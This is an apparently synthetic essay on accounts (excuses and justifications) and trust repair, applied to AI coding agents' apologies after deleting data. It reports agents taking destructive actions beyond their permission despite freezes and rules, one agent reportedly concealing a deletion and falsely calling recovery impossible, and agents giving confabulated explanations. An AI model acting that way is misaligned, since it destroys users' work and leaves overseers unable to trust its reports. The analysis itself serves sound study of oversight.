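# Excuses and Justifications from AI Agents: Whether They Repair Trust, and What Happens When the Account Is Confabulated

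## What an account is: excuses, justifications and their acceptance

In sociology, an account is a statement someone makes to explain conduct that broke an expectation. Sociologists and social psychologists have studied accounts mainly in ordinary talk between people, and they divide them chiefly into excuses and justifications. AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out tasks such as editing files or sending messages, now produce statements of the same form after breaking a rule or an instruction. Such a statement may reassure the person who reads it and still be wrong about why the agent acted. Whether it can repair trust, and how useful it is when it gives the wrong cause, depends first on what accounts do among people.

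Suppose Ana borrows a car from her neighbour Ruth, promises to return it by six, and returns it at nine. If she says that a crash closed the motorway and held her up for three hours, she is giving an excuse. She accepts that Ruth should have had the car at six but denies that the delay was her doing. If she says that she came across a man with chest pains and drove him to hospital, she is giving a justification. She accepts that she chose to keep the car but maintains that the choice was right. If she says that she lost track of the time and is sorry, she is making a concession. If she insists that the car was outside Ruth's house at six and that Ruth failed to look, she is offering a denial.

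### Talk that bridges a gap

The standard classification comes from *Accounts* (1968), by the American sociologists Scott and Lyman. They defined an account as "a statement made by a social actor to explain unanticipated or untoward behavior". The behaviour may be the speaker's own or somebody else's, and the speaker may volunteer the account or give it when asked. They include explanations that people give silently to themselves, though they focus on what people say face to face.

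People don't ask for accounts of routine conduct. Scott and Lyman observe that in 1960s America, nobody asked a married couple why they lived together, and anyone who did seemed to be joking or unwell. They also distinguish accounts from explanations, which concern events where no one's propriety is in question and the answer has no serious consequences for the relationship. Ana gives an explanation when she describes how a gearbox works, and an account when she says why she was late. These distinctions rest on a larger claim that accounts help make society possible, because people constantly fall short of what they promised and talk repairs the damage before it turns into a conflict.

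The idea has an older source in *Ações situadas e vocabulários de motivos* (Wright Mills, 2016), the Portuguese translation of a 1940 article, which treated motives as words. On this view, a motive is an answer that people give when someone questions an act, and it is adequate if it satisfies the questioner, who may be the actor. Each type of situation has its own stock of acceptable answers, a "vocabulary of motives". Before acting, people also ask themselves what they could say if they did a thing, and they often drop the plan when they can find no reason that others would accept.

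C. Wright Mills rejected the search for a "real" motive behind the stated one. He held that an investigator can find only another verbalisation behind the first. He allowed that a stated motive can be a lie, but wanted proof before anyone called it one, and said he was more interested in the social function of motives than in the sincerity of the people who state them. *Reexamining Mills on Motive* (1991) argues that sociology came to neglect motive because it replaced Max Weber's concern, the meaning an act has for the person who does it, with a concern with talk about motives. This criticism seems fair as applied to accounts. The theory that grew from Mills is useful for classifying what speakers claim and describing how listeners take it, but it contains no procedure for comparing the claim with the cause of the act.

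### Excuses

In an excuse, the speaker admits that the act was bad, wrong or inappropriate but denies full responsibility for it. Scott and Lyman take the distinction between excuses and justifications from the philosopher J. L. Austin and illustrate it with a soldier who has killed in combat. He justifies the killing if he says the dead were enemies and deserved it, and excuses it if he says killing is wrong but he was following orders. They also describe four common forms of excuse, but caution that the list is illustrative.

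An appeal to accident blames hazards that everyone recognises, or the clumsiness of the human body. It works because accidents are rare for any one person. Listeners apply what Scott and Lyman call a lay version of statistical curves. Ruth can believe Ana's excuse of a closed motorway once, but if Ana gives it every time she borrows the car, Ruth will blame Ana. The excuse loses credibility fastest when the listener cannot check it, as in Scott and Lyman's example of the latecomer who always blames traffic.

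"Defeasibility" is a legal term meaning that further facts can defeat a claim. Here the claim is that the actor knew what she was doing and willed it. A speaker can dispute her knowledge by saying that she lacked information or that somebody misled her, and can dispute her will by saying that somebody coerced her. The speaker can also say that drink, drugs or insanity impaired both. Scott and Lyman compare possible answers to the question "Why did you make her cry?" The accused can deny that he meant to, or deny knowing that his words would make her cry. A subtler reply is that he knew the subject was serious but could not judge how likely she was to cry. Bare denials of knowledge often fail, especially between people who know each other well, because people expect one another to foresee the ordinary results of what they do.

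A speaker who appeals to biological drives blames the body, for example by saying that men are just like that. This excuse belongs to a wider family of appeals to fate, and Scott and Lyman think it survives because the body is always present yet remains mysterious. Finally, a speaker who uses scapegoating presents their conduct as a response to what someone else did or was. Scott and Lyman quote a young man from Oscar Lewis's ethnography of a Mexican family, who says he began to stay away from home and look for trouble because of Antonia, the girl he loved but could not be with because she was his half-sister.

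### Justifications

A speaker who justifies an act accepts responsibility for it but claims that it had positive value in the circumstances, without disputing the general rule against it. For example, a person who pleads self-defence agrees that killing is generally forbidden but claims that it was permitted in this case.

Scott and Lyman took most of their list from criminology. In *Techniques of Neutralization*, Sykes and Matza (1957) tried to explain why young offenders break laws that they seem to believe in. According to the prevailing theory, delinquents belong to a subculture that inverts respectable values. Sykes and Matza thought this fitted the evidence badly, since many delinquents feel guilt or shame, admire honest people, and sharply limit whom they consider it acceptable to rob. They conceded that much of the evidence for guilt was clinical or impressionistic. Social rules,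 they noted, allow exceptions for war, need and so on, and criminal law itself recognises defences, so they proposed instead that delinquents stretch those defences further than a court would.

Sykes and Matza described five techniques. One of them, the denial of responsibility, Scott and Lyman moved across to the excuses, under defeasibility, which is where their definition puts it. They kept the other four as justifications:

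- In a denial of injury, the speaker admits the act and says that it hurt nobody who matters, or hurt them trivially. Sykes and Matza give the examples of vandalism as "mischief" and car theft as "borrowing".
- In a denial of the victim, the speaker admits the harm and says that the person deserved it. The offender becomes an avenger, as when a pupil wrecks the classroom of an unfair teacher. A victim who is absent or unknown is also easier to forget.
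- Condemnation of the condemners shifts attention to the accusers, who have done the same or worse and escaped punishment.
- In an appeal to loyalties, the speaker says that the act was right because it served people to whom she owed allegiance or affection.

Scott and Lyman added two justifications to this list, the sad tale and self-fulfilment. A sad tale is a selection of facts, often a distorted one, that presents the speaker's past as a run of misery leading to the present state. For example, a psychiatric patient says that he was studying for a master's degree at night while holding a job, and that the load became too much. They found self-fulfilment in their interviews in San Francisco, where an LSD user told them that the whole point of the drug was to expand consciousness. Neither fits well as a justification. The patient seems to be asking for less blame, which is the purpose of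 an excuse. The LSD users, by the interviewers' report, saw nothing wrong in what they did, and so were close to denying that they owed any account.

Criminologists have not always needed to distinguish excuses from justifications. *A Model of Neutralization Techniques* cites a definition of neutralisations that covers both, which makes sense for a theory of crime because either can ease an offender's guilt. Wright Mills had noticed that people abandon acts for which they can find no acceptable reason. Sykes and Matza later argued that neutralisations may precede an act and make it possible, as well as shielding the offender from blame afterwards.

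### Responsibility and entitlement

A person who is reproached can do more than offer an excuse or a justification. In 1990, the social psychologist Peter Schönbach described an "account episode" with four stages: someone violates a norm, an opponent reproaches them, they give an account, and the opponent evaluates it. He divided accounts into concessions, excuses, justifications and refusals. Refusal covers what this section has so far called denial.

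The philosopher Khalifa, in *Contrastive explanations as social accounts*, makes the distinctions in Schönbach's scheme exact by restating them in terms of entitlement and commitment. A person is entitled to act in a certain way when doing so carries no penalty. She is committed when a norm obliges her to act and she faces a penalty if she fails, though Khalifa adds that "responsible" is sometimes the better word. A reproach combines the two notions. Ruth holds Ana responsible for the late car and believes Ana was not entitled to keep it late. Ana can accept or reject each of these claims, so she has four possible replies.

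| Reply | Does Ana accept responsibility? | Does she claim entitlement? | What she tells Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concession | Yes | No | She lost track of the time |
| Excuse | No | No | A crash closed the motorway |
| Justification | Yes | Yes | She drove a sick man to hospital |
| Refusal | No | Yes | The car was back at six |

A speaker who excuses herself gives up the entitlement to avoid responsibility, while one who justifies herself accepts responsibility to keep the entitlement. Khalifa also uses the scheme to explain why people usually offer excuses or justifications rather than concessions or refusals. A speaker who concedes loses her entitlement and is often sanctioned, while a refusal tends to make the opponent angrier because it looks like an attempt to get away with something.

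The table simplifies in two ways. Responsibility comes in degrees, and Scott and Lyman's definition of an excuse requires only that the speaker deny *full* responsibility. The line between justification and refusal also depends on how one describes the norm. In Khalifa's running example, John leaves the dishes dirty and his roommate Tim complains. John's sample justification is that they had agreed he need only wash up every other week. But under that agreement, one could equally say that John broke no norm, which makes his reply look like a denial. Depending on how the two understand the rule, John is either claiming an exception to it or correcting Tim about what it is.

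A reference article from EBSCO explains that the law in effect condones an act when a court finds it justified, but not when the court merely excuses the offender.

### An account on both sides of the line

A short reply can be both an excuse and a justification. *Cooperative Accounts* (Poulson, Carter and Crowley, 2017) describes four game wardens who were setting up a checkpoint in a national forest in Virginia when a hunter dragged a freshly killed deer into the road. The deer had no tag. Hunters must tag their kill so that the authorities can keep count, and a missing tag suggests poaching. A warden told him in a friendly way that the first thing he had to remember was to tag his deer. The hunter replied that he had tracked the deer for a long time and that, with the day getting warm, he had gutted it quickly and wanted it out of the heat so that it would not go to waste. He said he had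 not thought about the tag until he saw the warden.

Poulson and colleagues read the forgetting as an excuse of defeasibility, since the hunter lacked the relevant thought and intent. They read the concern about waste as a justification, because he asserts a positive value and perhaps a loyalty. By Khalifa's test, the hunter seems to contradict himself, since he both disowns and claims responsibility, and both gives up and claims entitlement. But he is talking about two things. He justifies the hurry and excuses the missing tag, and he uses the hurry to make the forgetting believable. To classify an account, a listener therefore has to ask which conduct each part covers.

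The warden also contributed to this account, because by telling the hunter to "remember" he suggested forgetting before the hunter had offered any reason. Poulson and colleagues call this a projected account, and they object to the usual view that an offender presents an account and a judge then evaluates it. The kind of account a listener receives depends partly on how the listener asks. They cite research by Cody and McLaughlin on speeding tickets, in which police officers who suggested a justification, such as that the driver must be hurrying somewhere important, were likely to hear a justification, whereas officers who only stated the offence or seemed hostile got refusals.

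In other cases, the words alone don't show whether an account is an excuse or a justification. "I did it for my brother" is on its face an appeal to loyalties, and so a justification. Scott and Lyman point out in a note that it becomes an excuse if the speaker admits the act was wrong and says that love or fear of her brother overpowered her. Obedience to orders can also be either. Scott and Lyman's soldier uses it as an excuse, and EBSCO lists a superior's orders among the defences that lawyers may classify either way. To tell which is meant, one has to ask the speaker whether she thinks the act was wrong, and she may not have decided until someone asked.

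### When a listener honours an account

To honour an account is to accept it, and Scott and Lyman say that the relationship then returns to equilibrium. In Khalifa's terms, the opponent grants the speaker the responsibilities and entitlements she claimed. If Ruth honours the story of the closed motorway, she agrees that Ana did not cause the delay, but she still thinks the six o'clock deadline applied. If she honours the story of the hospital, she agrees that Ana was free to keep the car. Neither form of acceptance need cancel a penalty. The warden in Virginia let the hunter keep his deer but still wrote him a citation, and afterwards remarked that he seemed a "good guy".

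Whether an account is accepted depends mostly on what the listener already takes for granted. Scott and Lyman call these assumptions background expectations, a term they take from the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, and describe them as things that "everybody knows". If a man who looks dejected says he has family problems, people stop asking, because everybody knows that family problems make people dejected. The same answer can explain why he drinks or why he has not married. A millionaire who says he is miserable because he is a failure puzzles his listeners, because everybody knows that millionaires are not failures. Expectations also vary with the relationship. A wife may sympathise with a husband who is downcast because his team lost, but he would be unwise to give his employer the same reason.

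According to Scott and Lyman, listeners refuse an account when they find it illegitimate or unreasonable. An account is illegitimate when the offence is too grave for it, or when the speaker offers it to people who do not accept that kind of reason. A person may be forgiven for carelessly letting a pet turtle drown, but is much less likely to be forgiven for the same carelessness with a baby. A drug user's justification may succeed among bohemians and fail in court. Courts also reject ignorance of the law, which friends may accept as an excuse. Citing an organisation's rule is normally reasonable, since everybody knows that people follow rules, but the trials of Nazi war criminals showed the limits of that account.

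Listeners find an account unreasonable when they cannot fit the stated motive into anything that people are known to do. Scott and Lyman describe a secretary who put her arm into a lit oven and explained that voices had told her to, as a punishment for her evil nature. She may well have been reporting her experience faithfully, but her account became a ground for committing her to an asylum. The man with the family problems, by contrast, can end the questioning with an account he doesn't believe himself. Listeners can therefore reject a sincere account and accept an insincere one.

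Lewis's ethnography contains a less extreme example of the point about expectations. A wife finds red stains on her husband's shirt, and he says they are paint from work. She furiously rejects this excuse, and in telling the story she makes it plain that she would have put up with an appeal to a man's sexual appetite but could not stand being made a fool of. That appeal would have admitted more, but she would have found it more acceptable because everybody in her world took it for granted that men were like that.

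Whether an account is accepted depends on its manner as well as its content. A daughter who comes home late and blames a long film may fail to convince her mother because she looks agitated. Children who have an acceptable explanation for fighting, such as self-defence, can still get into trouble for swearing as they give it. Military officers owe their subordinates no account, and people of lower rank can avoid giving one by, for example, saying that it is a long story or referring the questioner to a superior or a doctor. Scott and Lyman support these claims with examples from ethnographies, interviews and common observation, but they do not measure how often listeners honour one kind of account rather than another. Experimenters can use their taxonomy to decide which accounts to compare, but it does not predict the result.

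### Trust, and explanations that nobody checked

A person can honour an account without trusting whoever gave it. Trust is a willingness to leave something that matters in someone else's care, expecting them to treat it well, without being able to fully watch or control what they do. Ruth may believe everything Ana said about the hospital, stay on good terms with her, and still decline to lend her the car on a day when Ruth has a train to catch. Trust repair is a rise in trust, after a violation, caused by something the violator says or does rather than by the passage of time or by forgetting.

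Researchers commonly divide a person's perceived trustworthiness into three judgements. Ability is competence at the task, such as whether Ana can drive, plan a journey and keep track of time. Benevolence is concern for the other person's interests, such as whether Ana minds that Ruth is without a car. Integrity is adherence to principles the other person finds acceptable, such as keeping promises. A single breach can damage one of these judgements without damaging the others, so Ruth might think Ana is hopeless at managing time but still honest.

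Confabulation is a sincere-sounding but false or ungrounded explanation, given without intent to deceive. The word comes from the study of patients with memory disorders, who fill gaps in their memory with invented events and believe what they say. Psychologists have since applied it to healthy people who explain their own choices. Suppose the roads were clear and Ana was late because she was enjoying herself and did not want to leave. If she now tells Ruth that traffic held her up, and believes it, she is confabulating rather than lying. An explanation can also be ungrounded without being false. If Ana has no memory of the drive and says "traffic" because that is what usually makes people late, she may be right, but her statement gives Ruth no evidence about what happened that evening.

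Scott and Lyman would classify both the confabulated traffic story and the true one as appeals to accident, because they sort accounts by what the speaker claims. A follower of Wright Mills could add that accounts never had to be true to have their social effect. But the real cause matters to Ruth when she decides whether to lend the car again, because a traffic jam may never recur, while a guest who hates to leave a party will probably be late next time too.

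## What AI agents say after breaking a rule, and how that text is produced

People who let an AI agent work on their files are in Ruth's position when the files disappear. The agent usually offers an account of what it did, and the owner has to decide whether to give it access again. Five such episodes from 2025 and 2026 became public in enough detail to compare what the agent was told, what it did and what it wrote afterwards.

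### Five incidents

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with the coding agent of Replit, whose platform lets people make software by describing what they want. By SaaStr's own account, he had declared a freeze on all changes and repeated it in eleven all-caps warnings. The agent kept making changes and deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin asked it, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. The agent agreed that it had, called this "a catastrophic failure on my part", and, when Lemkin pressed it for a reason, wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking".

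The agent also told Lemkin that he could not get the data back, but he recovered it manually (Fortune, 2025). The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature covering database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, and the database Lemkin's team thought was a test copy was the live one. Replit's first fix was to separate the test and live databases.

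In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the loss in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026). The company was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and a standing rule forbade the agent from taking destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission. When the agent found login details that did not match, it responded by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held both the live data and the recent backups, and the deletion took nine seconds. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, the agent used an access token that nobody at the company had realised would permit the deletion.

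When Crane asked it to explain itself, the agent listed the rules it had violated. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, quotes more of the reply, including "I decided to do it on my own to 'fix' the credential mismatch". The outage lasted thirty hours, and the company recovered its data two days later. Crane blamed the agent less than the industry, which in Crane's view connects agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards.

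In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 was making a routine backup for a developer when it mistook his home directory for a temporary copy and deleted it. Its explanation, "Sorry, typo", is the shortest of these accounts. Tom's Hardware used it in the headline of *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*.

In September a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair software for analysing stock-options data. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, quotes his instruction as "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original". Ten repairs went well, but the eleventh required the agent to rebuild the copy. According to Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, the agent found that the existing script could not update the copy in place, so it wrote its own script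 to delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 directory junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to other places on the disk. The script followed them into the live project. In 103 seconds it deleted 55,550 files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old copy and 48,218, according to the developer, to the project itself.

The agent then addressed the developer by name, told him to stop and read, and wrote "I broke something" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'I broke something'*). The script had already finished. The developer analysed the junctions himself, and nobody else has confirmed how much he lost. He published the story in a Reddit post that has since disappeared, as TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* noted.

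In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to correct the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026), which summarises Baude's own post, reports that he came back to a message admitting that Claude had deleted his final syllabus for the autumn and his 2023 lecture notes on constitutional law. Claude suggested restoring the files from Dropbox, and he recovered them all that way. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* quotes the agent's apology: "You're right to be angry. I deleted your files through my own carelessness". Baude had not told Claude to avoid deleting files, and few people would think to when asking for page numbers to be corrected. But Claude still broke an expectation, which is all that Scott and Lyman's definition of an account requires.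 The cause of the deletion is still unknown. Cross lists a misread instruction, a fault in the file-handling tools and overly broad permissions as possibilities.

| Incident | The agent's words | Type of account | Cause it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | "panicked instead of thinking" | Concession containing an excuse | Panic |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | "I decided to do it on my own" | Concession | An attempt to fix a login problem |
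| Home directory, August 2026 | "Sorry, typo" | Excuse, with an apology | A slip |
| 48,218 files, September 2026 | "I broke something" | Concession | None |
| Baude's notes, November 2026 | "through my own carelessness" | Concession | Carelessness |

Some of these codings are debatable. Panic fits what Scott and Lyman call defeasibility, because a person who pleads it says she was not in full control of her will, but the Replit agent pleaded panic while admitting everything Lemkin had accused it of. PocketOS's agent named a useful purpose, which would have been a justification if the agent had claimed that the purpose made the deletion right. Instead it put "fix" in quotation marks and added that it should have asked first. People sometimes plead carelessness as an excuse because it denies intent, but a careless person is still at fault, and the agent that wrote "my own" accepted that fault.

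The table contains no justifications and no denials, though SaaStr says that Replit's agent at first tried to conceal the deletion, which is close to a denial. The five cases are useful as examples, but they don't show how common each kind of account is, so they aren't evidence that agents nearly always concede. An incident reaches the news when someone loses a lot, is willing to say so in public, and has something quotable to show. Most of the headlines about these cases consist largely of the apology. An agent that persuasively justified breaking an instruction may have left its user with no complaint to post, and an agent that denied everything may have been believed.

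### Panic, carelessness and too much blame

Within days of the first Tom's Hardware report, readers commenting on it asked how a program can panic. In people, panic is a state of fear that displaces deliberation, and others can often see it. Nothing in the Replit case is evidence of fear. Fortune reports, however, that the agent described panicking in response to empty queries, meaning that it had asked the database for records and received none. Someone with the log could check whether the destructive command followed the empty results, and whether the agent wrote out any reasoning between them. If the command did follow them, the useful part of the account would be true, and "panicked" would be a human word added to it. SaaStr's article keeps "panicked" in quotation marks but repeats the agent's story as the explanation of what went wrong.

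Carelessness, by contrast, need not be a feeling. Someone is careless when she fails to take a precaution she should have taken, and in that sense an agent that deletes a folder without checking its contents has been careless. But the word fits almost every accidental deletion. Baude could not tell from it which check the agent had skipped, or whether a faulty tool had deleted the wrong files after the agent had specified the right ones. "Typo" is cruder but more informative, because a typing error would appear as a wrong path in the command, where the developer could look for it.

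An account can also accept too much blame. Readers suspect excuses because they serve the speaker, but a full confession seems to have no such motive, so a reader may take it as the complete story. In most of these cases, the confession was incomplete. Lemkin's company admits that it never imagined the test and live databases were the same. The developer who lost 48,218 files had no current copy of his project anywhere else. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that a bot that summarises Reddit discussions told him the community blamed him for neglecting basic practice. Crane traced his loss to failures at two vendors. When an agent attributes a deletion to its own carelessness, it draws attention to a supposed flaw in itself without mentioning the permissions that let it delete the files, and those permissions may remain unchanged.

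### How an agent comes to write an account

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far. A program uses those probabilities to pick one, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. An agent is a language model working in a loop with a surrounding program, often called a harness. When the model writes a command in an agreed format, the harness runs it and adds the output to the text. The text available to the model at a given moment is called its context. The model writes its account of a broken rule by the same process, token by token from its context.

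1. Before the act, the context holds the standing instructions from whoever set up the agent, the user's messages, and the commands and outputs so far. In many systems it also holds reasoning, which is text that the model writes for its own use before it answers or acts.
2. The model writes the command that breaks the rule. The harness runs it and adds the result, perhaps a count of deleted rows or an error message.
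3. The user notices, or the model's next steps turn up the damage. If the user complains, the harness adds the complaint to the end of the context.
4. The model writes a reply in the way it writes everything else, token by token, from the context. It has no separate routine for looking up the cause of the act. Its training makes some replies likelier than others: it has learned from an enormous quantity of human writing, including a great many apologies and excuses, and then from feedback that favours replies people approve of.
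5. Each sentence of the reply joins the context in turn. A reply that opens by calling the act a catastrophe is unlikely to go on to defend it, and once the word "panicked" is there, later answers will tend to repeat it.

A commenter on the Replit story said more bluntly that a model asked for its reasoning just takes from its training text an excuse common enough to be plausible. This explains the word "panicked" fairly well, but not the PocketOS reply, which named a credential mismatch, a detail no stock apology contains. The model drew on the session record as well as its training text, and that record can make much of the reply accurate.

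The record is also incomplete. It contains the command the model chose but not the probabilities behind the choice, so the model cannot tell from it how close it came to doing something else. It also omits facts that never entered the session. Junctions look like ordinary folders, and an agent that mistook them for folders could not have named them as the cause until something in the session revealed what they were. Replit's agent similarly lacked the documentation when Lemkin asked about recovery, but it answered anyway. Some harnesses replace the early part of a long session with a summary, and some discard the model's earlier reasoning, so the model may have to explain a decision without the text that led up to it.

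When a model explains a command that did damage, it may still have access to some trace of the calculation that led to the command. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process each new token using intermediate results from earlier tokens, including those in the command. But nothing ensures that the explanation uses that trace, and one pieced together from the visible record would read the same. How often such explanations are wrong has to be measured experimentally.

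One reply usually mixes claims that deserve different degrees of belief. Railway's records could confirm what Crane's agent said it had done, and anyone could check its claim about which rules applied by reading them. Its claim about why it had acted rested on much weaker evidence. The Verge made a similar point when it warned readers to be skeptical of some details of the story because the chatbot had reported them. Agents also make claims about what can be done next. Baude's agent correctly suggested Dropbox, while Replit's wrongly said that recovery was impossible, though both replies were contrite. Lemkin told Fortune that he would not rely on such a statement again but would have challenged it.

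After someone posted the opening of Crane's story on a FreeBSD forum, commenters argued over whether the agent had confessed. One said that a program that predicts tokens can no more confess than a deck of tarot cards can. Another replied that the word was accurate enough if it meant only that the agent had listed the rules it broke. The second commenter seems right about the list. But "confession" also suggests that a wrongdoer has disclosed what she already knew about her motives, and step 4 gives no reason to believe that this happened.

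### What the question puts into the answer

Lemkin's question was more leading than the game warden's hint to the hunter about forgetting. Lemkin named the act, said that the agent had no permission, and mentioned the freeze. The agent could produce a full confession by agreeing and elaborating, and its elaboration closely followed his accusation. A neutral request, such as asking for every command sent to the database that day and its output, would have given the model no accusation to agree with, and the natural reply would have been a list.

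The same influence appears elsewhere in that conversation. When somebody asked the agent to rate its misconduct out of 100, it answered 95, although nothing defined what the numbers meant. A day before the deletion, Lemkin had told it to write an apology email for earlier faults, and it wrote one that he considered partly untrue. Both times the agent produced what the prompt requested, so a person who asks an agent why it panicked should expect an answer that describes panic.

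Baude's case may show an agent changing its account after being reproached. According to Al Watan, the message he found after lunch mostly reported that Claude had found one wrong reference, between pages 484 and 485, had not made the corrections, and had deleted the files. It also proposed a way to restore them. The sentence about carelessness begins by telling Baude he is right to be angry, which reads like a reply to anger he had already expressed. If so, Claude first described what had happened and blamed its own carelessness only after he was angry.

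The reproach cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also concede without one. "I broke something" seems to have come before any complaint. Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, describes a clearer case from July 2026. A developer had given Claude Opus 5 broad permission to fix his website's database. The agent ran a command that needed a disposable "shadow" database, and gave the command the address of the live one. The tool empties a shadow database before using it, so it reset all 22 tables. Before anyone had accused it of anything, the agent broke off its routine progress reports to say that it had to stop and check for damage. In a second message, it said that the database was gone, that it was at fault, and that it had to tell him immediately. Training probably matters here as much as the user's tone. One of the FreeBSD commenters was glad that models had become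 apologetic again, after a phase when they talked back to anyone who pointed out a mistake. This is one person's impression, but it fits step 4, since different training would make different replies likely from the same context.

### Reasons written before the act and after it

The text of a reason can influence an action only if the agent writes it before acting. Suppose an agent working under a freeze writes in its reasoning, "The freeze covers code, and this is only the test database, so I can reset it", and then resets the database. That sentence was in the context when the model produced the command, so it could have helped cause the reset. If the agent instead writes the same sentence an hour later, in reply to a furious user, the sentence can't have influenced the reset, and at best it accurately reports something that did.

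Logs from before an act therefore have a value that later accounts lack. In the September case, the cleanup script was meant to clear away a copy that the old script could not update. That purpose preceded the deletion and explains why the agent was deleting anything, while the junctions explain why the deletion reached the live files. Together they explain the incident better than the agent's message, which gave no cause. For PocketOS, the value of the agent's explanation depends largely on when it first mentioned fixing the mismatch. If it wrote that down before contacting Railway, its later account repeats a reason that was at least present at the time. If the phrase first appeared in the reply to Crane, the model may have inferred the reason from the log, as an outsider could, by connecting a login error with the deletion that followed.

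Even a reason the model wrote before acting may not be the real one. The model might have written the same deletion command without it, and included the sentence about test databases only because reasoning usually contains sentences like that. To find out, someone has to run the agent again with the reason changed or removed.

Reasons written in advance are also subject to the pressures that shape excuses. The imagined sentence about the freeze could work like the neutralisations that Sykes and Matza thought came before an offence. It keeps the rule but makes an exception that allows the command. If the agent repeats the sentence afterwards, a listener will hear a justification, and this time the justification may have played a part in what the agent did. The owner could also learn from it that the wording of the freeze and the agent's belief that the database was only a test copy are worth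 fixing.

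## How an account changes what the listener expects

An excuse can restore trust by making a repeat seem less likely, while a justification can do so by making a repeat seem less bad. Before Ruth lends Ana the car again, she has to judge how likely Ana is to bring it back late and how much that would matter. The owner of a folder that an agent deleted makes the same two judgements when he decides whether to restore the agent's permissions.

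### Two routes back to trust

An excuse changes what the listener believes about the cause. If Ruth accepts that a crash closed the motorway, she attributes the delay to a rare event and expects few delays in future, but she dislikes late returns as much as before.

A justification still attributes the lateness to Ana's own choice. If Ruth accepts that Ana was late because she drove a sick man to hospital, she has no reason to expect Ana to act differently next time. Ruth may be surer than before that Ana would do the same, but she would mind it less.

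An excuse and a justification can each lower the listener's expected loss, which is the chance of a repeat multiplied by the loss it would cause. Suppose Ruth puts the chance of another late return at 35% and her loss from it at 10 points, which makes her expected loss 3.5. An excuse that lowers the chance to 22% reduces the expected loss to 2.2. A justification that leaves the chance at 35%, but persuades her that future delays would mostly be for good causes and that her average loss from them would be 4 points, reduces it to 1.4.

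An excuse fails if Ruth doesn't believe the fact it depends on, even if she and Ana agree about what matters. A justification can fail even when she believes the facts, because she also has to share the value behind it. If she thinks Ana should have called an ambulance and driven home, the cost stays at 10, and she has also learned that Ana will put a stranger ahead of a promise. So a justification that the listener believes but disagrees with can leave trust lower than if the speaker had said nothing.

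### An illustrative calculation

The fall from 35% to 22% follows from Bayes' rule, under which a listener raises her belief in a cause in proportion to how strongly that cause predicts what she has heard. Suppose Ruth considers three possible causes. A one-off fault, such as a closed road, seldom recurs. Poor ability, such as a habit of misjudging journey times, recurs fairly often. Different priorities, meaning that Ana doesn't much care about the deadline, recur most often. All the figures are invented for illustration.

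| Cause | Belief before the excuse | Chance of a repeat | Chance that Ana gives this excuse | Belief after the excuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off fault | 0.4 | 5% | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| Poor ability | 0.3 | 40% | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Different priorities | 0.3 | 70% | 0.2 | 0.11 |

Before Ana speaks, Ruth's expected repeat rate is 0.4 × 5% + 0.3 × 40% + 0.3 × 70%, which is 35%. After hearing the excuse, Ruth multiplies the probability she gave each cause by the chance of hearing that excuse if the cause were the real one. The products are 0.32, 0.15 and 0.06, which add up to 0.53. Dividing each product by 0.53 gives her revised beliefs, shown in the last column, and her expected repeat rate falls to about 22%.

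The excuse has this effect only because, in the table, Ana is more likely to give it when it is true. Suppose instead that on half of all occasions she ignores the cause and gives the excuse with probability 0.5. The chances in the fourth column then become 0.65, 0.5 and 0.35, and the expected rate falls only to about 28%. If she always ignores the cause, all three chances are 0.5, Ruth's beliefs don't change, and the rate stays at 35%. How much the excuse should reassure Ruth therefore depends on when Ana gives it, which Ruth can't learn from the wording because it is the same in each case. An apology that an agent produced after every kind of failure would likewise leave the listener's beliefs unchanged.

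The calculation also makes precise Scott and Lyman's remark that listeners apply rough statistics to excuses. Suppose Ruth accepts Ana's excuse that the road was closed and lends her the car, and Ana is late again. Since one-off faults seldom recur, Ruth now gives more weight to the other two causes and puts the chance of a repeat at about 46%. If Ana gives the same excuse, that chance falls only to about 36%, slightly above where it stood before Ruth had heard any excuse.

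### The questions a listener asks

Ruth may not think in probabilities, but she has to decide what sort of thing happened. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) proposes a path model of blame, in which a person decides this by answering a series of questions. She notices that an event broke a norm and asks whether somebody caused it. If so, she asks whether that person acted intentionally, and the answer determines what she asks next.

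If the act was intentional, the observer considers the person's reasons. Good reasons reduce blame to a minimum, while bad ones leave it at its highest. If the act was unintentional, the observer doesn't consider reasons, but asks whether the person should have prevented the event (obligation) and could have done so (capacity). If the answer to both is yes, blame for an accident can still be severe.

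Accounts fit this structure because each disputes one of the answers. Malle and colleagues give the example of a driver who hits the car beside him. "You were right in my blind spot" disputes capacity, and "I didn't mean to" disputes intention. If he says he was steering away from a girl in the crosswalk, he is offering a reason. On this view, justifications are socially acceptable reasons for intentional acts, and excuses are unpreventable causes of unintentional events.

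These definitions are narrower than Scott and Lyman's, and the two schemes classify coercion differently. Scott and Lyman count it as an excuse, while Malle and colleagues treat a crime committed under threat as intentional, and as justified to the extent that any reasonable person would have done the same.

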